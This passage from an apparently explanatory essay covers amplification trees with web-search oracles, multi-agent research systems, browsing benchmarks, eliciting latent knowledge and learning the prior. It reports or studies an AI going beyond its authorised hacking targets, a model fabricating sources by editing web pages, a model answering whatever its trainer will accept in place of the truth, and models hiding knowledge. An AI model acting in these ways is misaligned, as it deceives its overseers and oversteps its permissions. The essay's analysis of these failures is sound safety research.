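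A reasonable compromise is to let nodes search the live web and save each page they open, with the date. Anyone can then retrace the tree's reasoning from the evidence it had. The saved pages are less useful for rerunning the tree with changes, because a node that starts with a different query may need a page that nobody saved.

### Reading and acting

Somebody has to order a test to find out whether the tablets contain a contaminant. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that can act will also learn better, because the methods that teach a system to choose actions can also teach it which data are worth acquiring. The argument applies well to the tree, since one test could settle a question that a million more pages of notes would leave open.

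Nodes that can act can also tamper with their own evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. They point out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this if the model happened to try it. Their model could only send search queries and follow existing links. They judged the remaining risk very low, but thought that more capable models should meet a higher standard of proof before getting web access, even during training.

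Even a search can leave a lasting record. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2026, describes online shops that automatically turn search queries into permanent pages, even when no product matches. One node's query can thus become a page that another node finds, giving the nodes a crude shared memory that nobody designed.

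When many nodes act, their actions can also interfere with each other. A thousand leaves can safely read the same page, but they would harm a patient if each ordered a blood test for them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), about a product in which several models search together, notes that each action can change the environment for later steps, unlike in read-only research. One solution is to let nodes only propose experiments, and have a single node near the top remove duplicates and decide which ones to run. This delays the experiments, but gives a person a chance to refuse them.

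A node with the power to act may also exceed its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced that model in September 2026, reports a test on difficult or impossible hacking tasks. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself. A tree would also give thousands of nodes the chance to exceed their instructions.

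### One shared record or many fresh queries

Suppose 500 leaves need to know whether a manufacturer recalled the same batch. One of them can search and write the result in a record that every node can read, such as the shared memory that strong HCH already has. All 500 leaves then reason from the same fact, and any node that doubts it can check where it came from if the record includes the query, source and date.

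If the first leaf opened the wrong page, though, all 500 share its mistake, and at the top their agreement may look like 500 confirmations. Fresh queries give some protection. Suppose a search misleads a node one time in ten. If three nodes search independently and go with the majority, they are wrong

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent of the time, instead of 10 per cent. But three copies of the same person, typing similar words into the same search engine, will probably open the same wrong page, and a hostile page could fool them all. They would do better to use different sources, with one checking the regulator's website, say, and another asking a pharmacist.

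Fresh queries also use more resources, and on the live web, nodes can get different answers if something changes between their queries. For a fact that rarely changes, such as the melting point of a compound, a shared record with occasional spot checks seems better. A node that needs to know how many tablets a pharmacy has in stock should query again.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

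Neither the instant replies of HCH nor the fast model that iterated amplification trains makes any difference to how long a real experiment takes.

Suppose a cell culture takes two weeks to grow, and the result of each culture determines which one to grow next. Twenty rounds take 40 weeks. A billion nodes could discuss each result and choose the next culture within seconds, but they would still have to wait two weeks for it to grow. In general, if the longest chain of dependent experiments has d steps and each step takes time t, the tree takes at least d × t to finish, however many nodes it has.

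Ought makes a related distinction between recursion, in which a person calls on helpers, and iteration, in which each call to the person builds on the previous partial answer. It writes three rounds of iteration on a problem x as

f(x, n=3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost call has to finish before the next can start. Distillation can make each step faster when the steps are thoughts. A model could likewise learn to predict how a culture will turn out, but the nodes would then have a forecast instead of an observation.

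The tree can sometimes shorten the chain by running several experiments at once. Suppose a harmful mutation is at one of 1,048,576 positions along a stretch of DNA, and a two-week test shows only whether it is to the left or the right of a chosen point. Testing the midpoint each time takes twenty rounds, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. But m tests in the same round divide the remaining stretch into m + 1 pieces, so fewer rounds are needed:

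| Tests per round | Rounds | Weeks | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 31 | 4 | 8 | 124 |
| 1,023 | 2 | 4 | 2,046 |
| 1,048,575 | 1 | 2 | 1,048,575 |

The time saved comes from adding laboratory benches, not nodes. Cutting the time from 40 weeks to 20 takes only ten extra tests, but cutting it from four weeks to two takes more than a million. Larger batches of tests also produce more chance findings. The method works only because the researchers can list all the useful tests before they start. If the third round reveals a contaminant that nobody expected, the researchers could not have ordered the test for it in the first round.

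More thinking can still reduce the number of rounds by finding a better experiment, but some measurements, like the ten-year one for the transit system, can't be hurried.

Experimental results can also serve as training data. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* notes that one can train a model on questions nobody can answer yet, as long as an experiment can settle them. It adds that such questions are still unlikely to cover everything the model has learnt.

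Rounds are much shorter when the experiment runs on a computer, and AI agents already do a good deal of that work. According to OpenAI's figures for its own research, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They had a 79 per cent success rate at monitoring training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. At a 46 per cent success rate, a chain of twenty two-to-four-hour tasks would take about 43 attempts on average, assuming that each retry has the same chance of success and that somebody notices every failure.

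### From WebGPT to teams of search agents

WebGPT was an early example of a node with an oracle. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question and the text of the current page. It responded with one command, such as to search, click, scroll or quote a passage. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model remembered earlier steps only through the summary. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer using the passages it had quoted.

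To train it, Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The best version generated 64 answers to each question and chose the one ranked highest by a second model trained on the comparisons. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69 per cent of the time.

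It did less well on questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. 75 per cent of its answers were true, but only 54 per cent were both true and informative, and it sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their training encouraged the model to choose references that the judges would find convincing, even if they didn't represent the evidence fairly.

Christiano and a colleague, Beth Barnes, suggested the WebGPT project, but Nakano and colleagues mention iterated amplification only as one way a model might help people evaluate its answers. WebGPT could search the web, but a single model did all the browsing, without a tree of helpers.

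In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans the work, saves the plan, and typically creates three to five subagents, giving each a part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and report back, and the lead agent can then send out more of them. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims to their sources. Subagents can also save long results to files and pass back only references, much as nodes pass pointers in strong HCH.

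The system, with Claude Opus 4 leading and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, it split the list among its subagents and found the answers, whereas the single agent searched slowly and failed. Anthropic also says working in parallel cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex questions.

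These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that dividing the question was what helped. The system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. A single agent allowed as many tokens as the full system might have closed much of the gap, although one agent can only make use of a limited amount of text, and subagents with separate context windows are a way to use more.

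Many of the failures came from poor delegation. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" without further detail, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Testers noticed that the system preferred search-optimized websites to academic papers. The lead agent also had to wait for the slowest subagent to finish and could not redirect any of them in the meantime.

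Anthropic never describes the system as amplification. The system looks like a shallow tree with an oracle at the leaves, but Anthropic's description includes no distillation step.

### What browsing scores measure

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the people who wrote the BrowseComp questions confirmed that the models of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, could not solve them. By September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra working alone.

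Several models have scores both for a single agent and for a team. The figures below come from R&D World (2026), Steel.dev's leaderboard, and Anthropic's correction to its Claude Opus 4.6 report. The models' developers reported most of these figures themselves.

| Model | One agent (%) | Several agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
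| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9 | 78.4 |

The team does better in every row, by about two to five points. For Mythos 5, that means getting 44 per cent fewer questions wrong. But Steel.dev cautions that its entries differ in tools, computing budgets and ways of managing context, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from dividing the work.

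Anthropic notes that some answers have also leaked onto the public web, in academic papers, blog posts and elsewhere, where a model taking the test can find them. After improving its checks for this, Anthropic lowered both scores for Opus 4.6 by only 0.24 points.

What the models already know matters far more. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study by Fan and colleagues in which MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp from memory, without search tools. When the researchers restored the search tool but removed every document that supported the answers, MiniMax's score fell to 8.0 per cent. Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5 to 2.3 per cent. The Decoder takes this to mean that searching leads agents to abandon correct hunches. That may be right, though a careful researcher might also drop a hunch after failing to confirm it.

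The agents' use of search is harder to excuse. More than half of the queries came from the model's own ideas rather than from anything it had found. When a search did return useful evidence, the agents used it less than a third of the time, and a node that ignores most of the relevant replies can't learn much from an oracle.

For the tree, we want to measure how much an answer adds when we hold the question, the person and the starting model fixed. BrowseComp scores mix this with what the model had already learnt. Fan and colleagues therefore wrote LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. They drew on sources such as earthquake catalogues and film databases, and left out famous events. The set needs regular replacement because later models may learn the same facts in training.

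## Drawing on what a trained model has learnt

MiniMax M2.5 could answer so many BrowseComp questions without searching because it had trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A developer who used iterated amplification today would almost certainly start from such a model, so X might know things that no copy of H knows.

Some of that knowledge is closer to judgement than to memory. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Five people were right about 60 per cent of the time. A language model reached 80 per cent whether it learnt from the correct answers or from labels it had generated itself. It did worse when it learnt from people's labels, nearly half of which were wrong.

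Iterated amplification could waste knowledge in the same way. If H ignores X and guesses, X learns to guess like H. If H passes on X's reply, the tree keeps the 80 per cent, but H needs a reason to trust that reply. With blog posts, H can test X on a few hundred whose authors have identified themselves. A node can also check a melting point that X gives by looking it up. So the tree can safely use what X has learnt whenever some node can check it, but knowledge that nobody can check remains a difficulty.

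### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano proposed counting information as accessible if people can check it directly at least once during training, given other accessible information. For example, they can check a prediction of what someone will say next by waiting for her to speak, but they can't directly check a claim about what she is thinking.

Information can also become accessible by transfer, when the simplest model that provides one piece of information also provides another. For example, if the simplest way to predict the next day is a complete physical simulation, the same simulation may also predict the next year. Christiano thought this kind of transfer was unreliable, and didn't know whether long-range predictions were accessible.

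Information is accessible if people can reach it by checking or by transfer, in one step or in several that each build on information already reached. Everything else is inaccessible. For example, a patient can tell whether she is coughing, but not what her immune system is doing. A model that predicts coughs well may have learnt a lot about immune systems, because that helps it predict coughs. But it outputs only those predictions, and somebody would have to add machinery to turn its other knowledge into statements.

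Christiano expected people who relied only on accessible information to lose to AI systems that used inaccessible information as well. He compared such people to a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. The company would use up whatever it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

### Saying what the trainer will accept

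Suppose a model already predicts Alice's behaviour, and developers want to use it to find out whether she is happy. They can't check the answer, so they reward answers that are plausible and consistent with what they can check. Training might produce a model that puts its internal representation of Alice into words, or one that predicts which answer the developers will find most believable and gives that. Christiano calls the second behaviour the instrumental policy.

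Let L(x, y) be the penalty that training assigns to answer y on question x. The instrumental policy gives whichever answer has the smallest penalty, so

L(x, instrumental answer) = min L(x, y) ≤ L(x, honest answer)

This is true however the developers design L, as long as the model can predict L well. A weak model can't, so it might do better by being honest, but that advantage disappears as models improve. At best, the developers can make honesty do as well as predicting L, and only if the true answer always looks best.

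*Introduction to inaccessible information* gives an example in which the true explanation looks wrong to the trainer. A model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today, because he refuses it every third day. Today also happens to be cold, and the trainer may well prefer the explanation that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days. If the truth looks wrong like this on three questions in a hundred, the honest model loses marks on those three, while the instrumental model, which gives the answers the trainer prefers, loses none.

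The instrumental policy may also be simpler to learn. The model only has to replace each question with "What answer will please the person training me?", whereas an honest model has to build a translator from its own concepts to ours. But the instrumental policy probably takes more computation per answer, since the model has to work out what is true and then what to say about it. Christiano thought a preference for policies that use less computation might help a little. He did not want to give up the preference for simple models in exchange, because developers who did so would fall behind.

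He concluded that amplification was unlikely to be enough on its own. The tree would eventually need knowledge that amplification never produces, and distillation can't pass on knowledge that is missing from the tree's output. He thought every other approach he knew of had the same problem, and he still regarded amplification as the best concrete strategy available.

A reader asked Christiano whether this undermined his earlier proposal, in which an AI system would pursue what its user would want after thinking things over. He agreed that it might, because what a user would want on reflection depends on how good their situation really is, and that can be inaccessible too. His example was the question of which action would leave someone best placed to flourish in the long run. The answer depends on which technologies will turn out to be valuable, what the political situation is, and whether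 someone is manipulating the person who asks. A model might have learnt to judge such things by trial and error, but the trainer would have no way to confirm that it was reporting its judgement.

### Universality

If the tree knew everything X knew, the instrumental policy would gain nothing by misleading it. Christiano calls this property universality and tries to define it in *Towards formalizing universality*.

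Let T be the tree and C some other computation, such as a trained model. We can find out what T believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so we have to ascribe beliefs to it. For example, we might watch C play chess, assume that it is trying to win, and infer that it thinks a certain line favours black. Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C, and wants T to be better informed than C under all of them.

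Write E for our own expectations, Eᵀ for the tree's and Eᶜ for those we ascribe to C. The tree epistemically dominates C if, for every bounded quantity Y and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[Y | Φ(Eᵀ, Eᶜ)] = E[Eᵀ[Y] | Φ(Eᵀ, Eᶜ)]

Our estimate of Y matches the tree's, even after we learn C's different estimate. If the tree puts a patient's chance of a rash at 20 per cent and C puts it at 70, our estimate is still 20. A way of building trees is universal if, for every C, it can produce a tree that dominates C. Christiano hoped that the tree would need only some fixed multiple of C's computing budget.

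The definition depends on whose expectations E describes. A system that relies on Alice's judgement can't be universal from Christiano's standpoint unless he thinks Alice knows everything he does. He saw this as a flaw in the definition that someone might later fix.

HCH could plausibly dominate a model whose reasoning people can follow. Suppose C works by deduction from rules it has picked up in training, one of them being that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. A tree that can see the training data can test the rule. Say the nodes start out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that twitches identify lies 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise expect them to be no better than a coin toss. If the rule is right in 18 cases out of 20, the odds in its favour become

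(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁸ × (0.1 / 0.5)² ≈ 16

or 16 to 1. The nodes can then make the same deductions as C.

Christiano was more worried about reasoning that works although nobody can see why. He imagined a stock-market forecaster that fills in a large matrix by following a set of rules and reads off one entry as its forecast. The other entries might encode true beliefs about the economy, but nobody has labelled them. The tree would have to search for a way to match entries to facts so that the match explains both the rules and the forecaster's success. He hoped this search would be about as hard as finding the forecaster was, but admitted that the argument was speculative.

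### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was known for reaching answers without any visible working. He once heard a puzzle about a street of houses numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x.

The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. A tree of patient people could try all 451 street lengths and find that only n = 288 works, with x = 204. Ramanujan solved the whole class of such problems at once, with a continued fraction. The one for √2 does the job:

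√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting the continued fraction off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, .... Every second value from 3/2 onwards equals (2n + 1)/(2x) for a street that works. One of these values is 577/408, which gives n = 288 and x = 204. Ramanujan said he had known immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, and had asked himself which one.

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu considers an automated theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. He accepts that people who break problems into explicit steps could check its results. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of the nearly 3,900 results Ramanujan left. But nobody has reproduced his way of finding them, and Zhu sees no reason to think explicit steps could reproduce it. If they can't, HCH doesn't epistemically dominate the prover, so it isn't universal.

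*Intuition* strengthens the objection by arguing that all thinking is like this to some extent. Most of us can catch a ball without knowing how we work out where it will land. Such abilities act as the smallest units of conscious thought, so a person can't split them into subquestions. People mostly acquire new ones through talent and long practice, and no node in HCH practises for 10,000 hours. Using an expert as the human in HCH helps, but the tree can't add many abilities of this kind to those the expert already has.

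One reader of Zhu's question guessed that HCH would have to analyse the prover to find out why it works, and then reason in the same way. This could take far more steps than running the prover. If understanding a program of n steps takes 10n steps, understanding a million-step prover takes ten million. If it takes n² steps, the total is a trillion, and the reader thought the number might grow faster than any power of n. For instance, the nodes might first have to develop a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements in order to see what the prover was approximating.

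The same reader doubted that iterated amplification could keep up with developers who let training find whatever works, if overseers must understand everything a model does while they train it. Those overseers would in effect be writing a program by hand in small steps. A tree could use only the computations that it can understand within its budget. That would be safer, but it would rule out Ramanujan's theorems as well as the dangerous programs.

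Christiano replied that the overseers need to know what facts the model has learnt, but don't need to understand how it works. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably learns no facts that the person running it doesn't already know, yet running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

### What a track record can establish

Christiano also said that a universal tree may rely on an intuition simply because it works. The nodes can check the prover's record, and if its theorems have always been correct, they can accept the next one without knowing where it came from. The tree has to do more only when the intuition also implies things that nobody can verify.

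Compare two hypotheses. G is that the prover's statements are true in general, and S is that they are true only where we can check them. Both predict a perfect record on the checkable statements, so by Bayes' rule

P(G | record) / P(S | record) = P(G) / P(S)

If S was a tenth as likely as G at the start, it is still a tenth as likely after 3,900 correct theorems, so which one the nodes favour depends on what they believed before they saw the record. Christiano would favour G when it is the simpler hypothesis, as it often is.

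His questioner worried that S might end up with a probability of nearly 50 per cent, and that the scheme would have to make many such bets. Even at odds of ten to one in favour of G, ten independent bets would all succeed only about 39 per cent of the time. Christiano asked where the 50 per cent came from, and added that S alone probably wouldn't be catastrophic. The dangerous case is a process with aims of its own, which makes true statements to earn trust and later exploits it. Its record would look exactly like that of an honest process, so the tree would need some information about the process's internal workings.

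### When training learns faster than science

A year later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrated the problem with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system, the predictor, is given a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or would tamper with the camera, but the picture would still look fine. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering.

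The developers train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computations. A reporter is a "direct translator" if its answers convey the information in those computations, and a "human simulator" if it gives the answers a person would reach from watching the video. If the developers train only on cases that people understand, both kinds of reporter give the same answers on those cases, and nobody knows which one training will produce.

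Training on cases that would fool the human simulator is a natural but incomplete fix. Somebody who knows a secret weakness in the vault can design a plan around it and label the result correctly, while an onlooker who doesn't think of that weakness gets it wrong. But a reporter that simulates an onlooker who checks every weakness that people know of would still pass, and would then miss an attack based on some property of transistors that no one has discovered.

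So the developers need to understand more themselves, and they could use amplification to train assistants that propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the training works as well as anyone could hope and produces honest assistants that do science much faster than people can. They argue that the approach could still fail, because gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a neural network, may be a more efficient way to learn about the world than science.

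Their illustration is a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a network to predict how a protein folds might take much less computing than training one to explain why it folds that way. Suppose the predictor takes a million hours of computing to train, and the developers have another 100,000 hours available for understanding it. If a full explanation would take ten million hours, the assistants will uncover only part of what the predictor has learnt. A reporter that gives the best answer people could reach with those 100,000 hours will pass every test people can set, but it will fail to report tampering that depends on the rest of what the predictor has learnt.

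This argument shows that amplification could fail, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a strategy as soon as they found one plausible situation in which it failed. If a model's knowledge is mostly the sort found in books, the assistants might keep up with it. For other models, Christiano proposes learning the prior, which means searching for useful background text that people can read.

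The same work returned to the idea that answering honestly might take less computation. A direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, whereas a human simulator has to reason from the video again. The training questions might be too easy for this saving to matter, but the researchers found this failure less conclusive than the earlier ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead varies the quality of the model's evaluator during training, in the hope that the model will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This could still produce a model that simulates a very well-informed person.

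### Attempts to draw the knowledge out

There is reasonable evidence that models have knowledge their answers don't reveal. Much of it comes from activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" models, in which a simple probe could recover the right answer from the activations even when the model gave a wrong one. *MechELK* (2026) claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive, though that is one preprint's figure for its own method.

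For the blog posts, Wen and colleagues used no probes. Their method searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The number α sets the balance between them. The search typically starts with eight random labels and keeps revising the labels as it goes. The idea is that labels which predict one another probably reflect a single concept that the model already has.

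On tests of arithmetic and common misconceptions, the method did as well as training on the correct answers. The researchers also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average matched one trained with human labels, though it did worse at mathematics and coding. But the method finds only concepts that stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method's labels were no better than chance.

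That limitation matters a great deal when a tree is used to find the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of similar methods on data where something else stands out more than truth. They gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to each mathematics problem, and added a remark that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while adding stray punctuation instead usually lowered it by less than five. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning.

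The methods also had trouble with rare dangers. The researchers trained them on computer commands that were at least 99 per cent safe, then tested how well they ranked safe commands above malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one method scored above 0.75. It had learnt from easy questions with known answers about which of two numbers is larger, and scored 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a small one. Most methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic, so a node couldn't use their confidence to tell which questions the model could answer.

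Canavan and colleagues found no technique that reliably handled any of these problems. They used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and larger ones may do better. But people need these methods most when they have no correct answers to compare with, and then nobody would notice a failure.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it, then tried to extract the fact. One model, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but said it didn't know the user's gender. The most effective techniques didn't need access to the model's internals. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Reading the activations also helped, but less. The models could easily put these secrets into words, but a successor to AlphaFold may not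 be able to do that with what it knows about proteins.

A newer approach trains one model to describe the activations of another. The systems in *Activation Oracles* (2025) take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, which is very close to what a node in the tree would need. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn activations into written explanations. Automated investigators with this tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

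A node still couldn't assume that such descriptions are accurate. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that they can contain false claims and depend on which layer of the network the researchers read. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that an oracle can fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations, so an omission is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Even a correct answer may reveal little about what the model knows. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can score well by reconstructing the text that the model was reading and answering from that text, which the nodes could have read themselves.

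## Learning from data through text that people can read

Knowledge is hard to read out of a finished model partly because training didn't require the model to store it readably. Learning the prior, which Christiano proposed in 2020, would keep that knowledge readable throughout. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. In this version, a computer searches for useful background text instead of adjusting a network until it fits the data. People then use the text to judge new cases, and a model learns from their judgements.

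### Searching for a few useful pages

Suppose we have a large set of old forecasting questions, D, and know how each one turned out. We also have a set of questions about the coming years, D\*, and want good answers to them. The usual approach is to train a neural network on D and then run it on D\*.

Many rules can fit D equally well and still disagree about D\*. Which rule the network learns depends on its prior, meaning its bias toward some rules over others before training. That prior comes from the network's design and the way training adjusts the network, and nobody chose it for being sensible.

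People have more sensible preferences but less time. If D and D\* were both small, we could hire someone to study D and then forecast everything in D\*. If only D\* were large, we could pay people to forecast a random sample of it and train a model to imitate them on the rest. But nobody can study D if it contains billions of examples. A person might have time to read a few pages of background, Z, which could contain ways of extrapolating trends, some assumptions, and estimates of important quantities.

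The scheme looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every question x in D and its known answer y. Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability the person would give to y after taking Z for granted. By Bayes' rule, the Z with the highest total is the one this person ought to find most probable after learning from all of D. But each judgement involves only Z, or Z and a single example, so people can make these judgements without reading D.

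There would still be far too many judgements for people to make them all, so models learn to imitate them. Barnes describes four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various Zs are. They also judge how likely various answers are, given a particular Z. One model learns to predict the judgements of plausibility, and another learns to predict the judgements about answers.
2. A search uses the two models to score candidate Zs and looks for the highest total.
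3. As the search moves on to new candidates, people judge some of those too, and the models retrain. Otherwise the search might settle on a text only because the models had misjudged it.
4. People read the winning text, Z\*, and use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D\*. A final model trains on their answers and then answers the rest.

Most people can't say what log-probability they assign to a page of text, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two texts is more plausible, or which of two answers is more likely, and training the models on those comparisons.

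The search may be the hardest part. Training a neural network relies on gradients, which indicate how to change each number in the network to improve the score, but a string of words has no gradient. Christiano suggested having people propose hypotheses, or small changes to the current Z, and training a model to imitate their proposals. The search would then be limited to texts a person might have written.

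One reader wondered whether knowledge of D could end up hidden in the model that predicts people's answers, which would defeat the purpose of learning through readable text. Christiano replied that storing facts about D would not help this model, because it is trained only to match what a person would conclude from Z. A fact can improve the score only if it appears in Z, where the person can use it.

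### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photos of dogs. The people labelling the photos know what dogs are but can't name all the breeds. In the training set D, every husky happens to be on snow, while some huskies in D\* are on grass.

Two candidate texts both fit the training photos. The wolf text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The snow text says to call the dog a husky if the lower half of the picture is mostly white. A neural network may well learn something like the snow text.

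As an example with invented numbers, suppose that D contains 200 photos of huskies, and that someone following either text would give each photo a 95 per cent chance of showing a husky. Using natural logarithms, these photos add 200 × log 0.95, or about −10.3, to the score of each text, so they don't help us choose between the two. Suppose also that people find the wolf text 100 times as plausible as the snow text, because they know that a breed's name normally refers to the dog and not to the ground under it. The wolf text then scores higher by log 100, or about 4.6.

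| | Wolf text | Snow text |
|---|---|---|
| Relative plausibility before seeing D | 100 | 1 |
| Chance that a husky on snow is a husky | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that a husky on grass is a husky | 95% | 5% |

The choice of text makes no difference to how the training photos are labeled. But when the photos show huskies on grass, someone with the wolf text will label nearly all of them correctly, and someone with the snow text will get nearly all of them wrong.

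The data can still outweigh people's first impressions. Suppose D also contains a photo, taken on grass, of a malamute, another sled dog that looks like a wolf. The correct label is "not a husky". A person following the wolf text would give that label a 5 per cent chance, while a person following the snow text would give it 95 per cent. The photo therefore favours the snow text by 19 to 1, which reduces the wolf text's 100-to-1 lead to about 5 to 1. A second photo like it would bring the combined evidence for the snow text to 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, putting the snow text ahead by about 3.6 to 1.

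Here the data have led to the worse rule because neither text is quite right. A third text might add that malamutes also look like wolves but are heavier than huskies. If people find it a tenth as plausible as the wolf text, it starts 10 to 1 ahead of the snow text. It also gives the malamute photos the right label with 95 per cent confidence, so it keeps that lead. People's good judgement only helps here if the search finds the third text and they are shown it.

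The example also shows how much the result depends on the quality of the data. Two mislabelled photos of huskies on grass would have the same effect as the two malamutes. So would two photos of one malamute taken a second apart, because the sum counts every photo as separate evidence unless people learn from Z that it isn't.

A lead of 3.6 to 1 also leaves the wolf text with a 22 per cent chance of being the better of the two, and a scheme that only picked the winner would ignore that. Christiano therefore lets Z express uncertainty. For an epidemic, Z might give a range of 2 to 3 for the average number of people each patient infects. People then use the whole range in their predictions, and the prior term penalises Z more the further the range of beliefs in it is from the one they started with.

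### Keeping the model on familiar ground

In the usual approach, the network has to generalize from photos with snow to photos with grass by itself. In learning the prior, people do this by reading Z\* and looking at the new photos. The final model only has to imitate those people on photos from the same collection as the new ones.

Suppose D\* contains a million photos, 3 per cent of them huskies on grass, and people label 10,000 chosen at random. About 300 of those will show huskies on grass, although D had none. The model can learn from these how people label such photos, and then label the other 29,700 or so. The training and test cases are independent and identically distributed (IID). The models that imitate people's judgements on D likewise train on samples of the photos and texts they have to judge. Christiano adds that a model trained only on D should not be run on D\*. One can train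 separate models, or a single model on samples from both.

Another reader asked whether this moves the problem back a step, since the model that imitates people is also a neural network with strange biases. Christiano answered that these biases matter much less when developers can draw as many samples as they like from the cases they care about. That is mostly right, but two networks of different designs will still classify some photos differently after training on the same labels, so part of the outcome depends on the design. Barnes similarly points out that if a model isn't good enough to imitate people well, the results depend on its weaknesses as well as on people's knowledge.

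The guarantee also covers only the collection that people sampled from. If a new camera changes how the photos look, somebody will have to label some of the new ones. The guarantee doesn't protect against deliberate attacks either. Christiano expected that tiny changes to an image could still fool a classifier trained this way, as they can fool existing classifiers.

People using Z\* may also be worse at the task than a network. Barnes thinks recognising a breed is probably much harder to explain in words than to teach with examples. She suggests adding diagrams to Z, but doubts that anyone knows how to write useful instructions about protein folding. Christiano acknowledges that a person with a few pages of notes won't match someone who has spent years practising on D, let alone a network trained on it, so he proposes using amplification to help people use a Z too long for them to read.

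### Why a poor prior might be dangerous

The strange inductive biases of neural networks make them need more data and sometimes learn the snow rule. Christiano argues that these biases may also be a safety problem. His argument begins with an idealised learner that considers every computer program, gives shorter programs more weight, and keeps those that predict the data.

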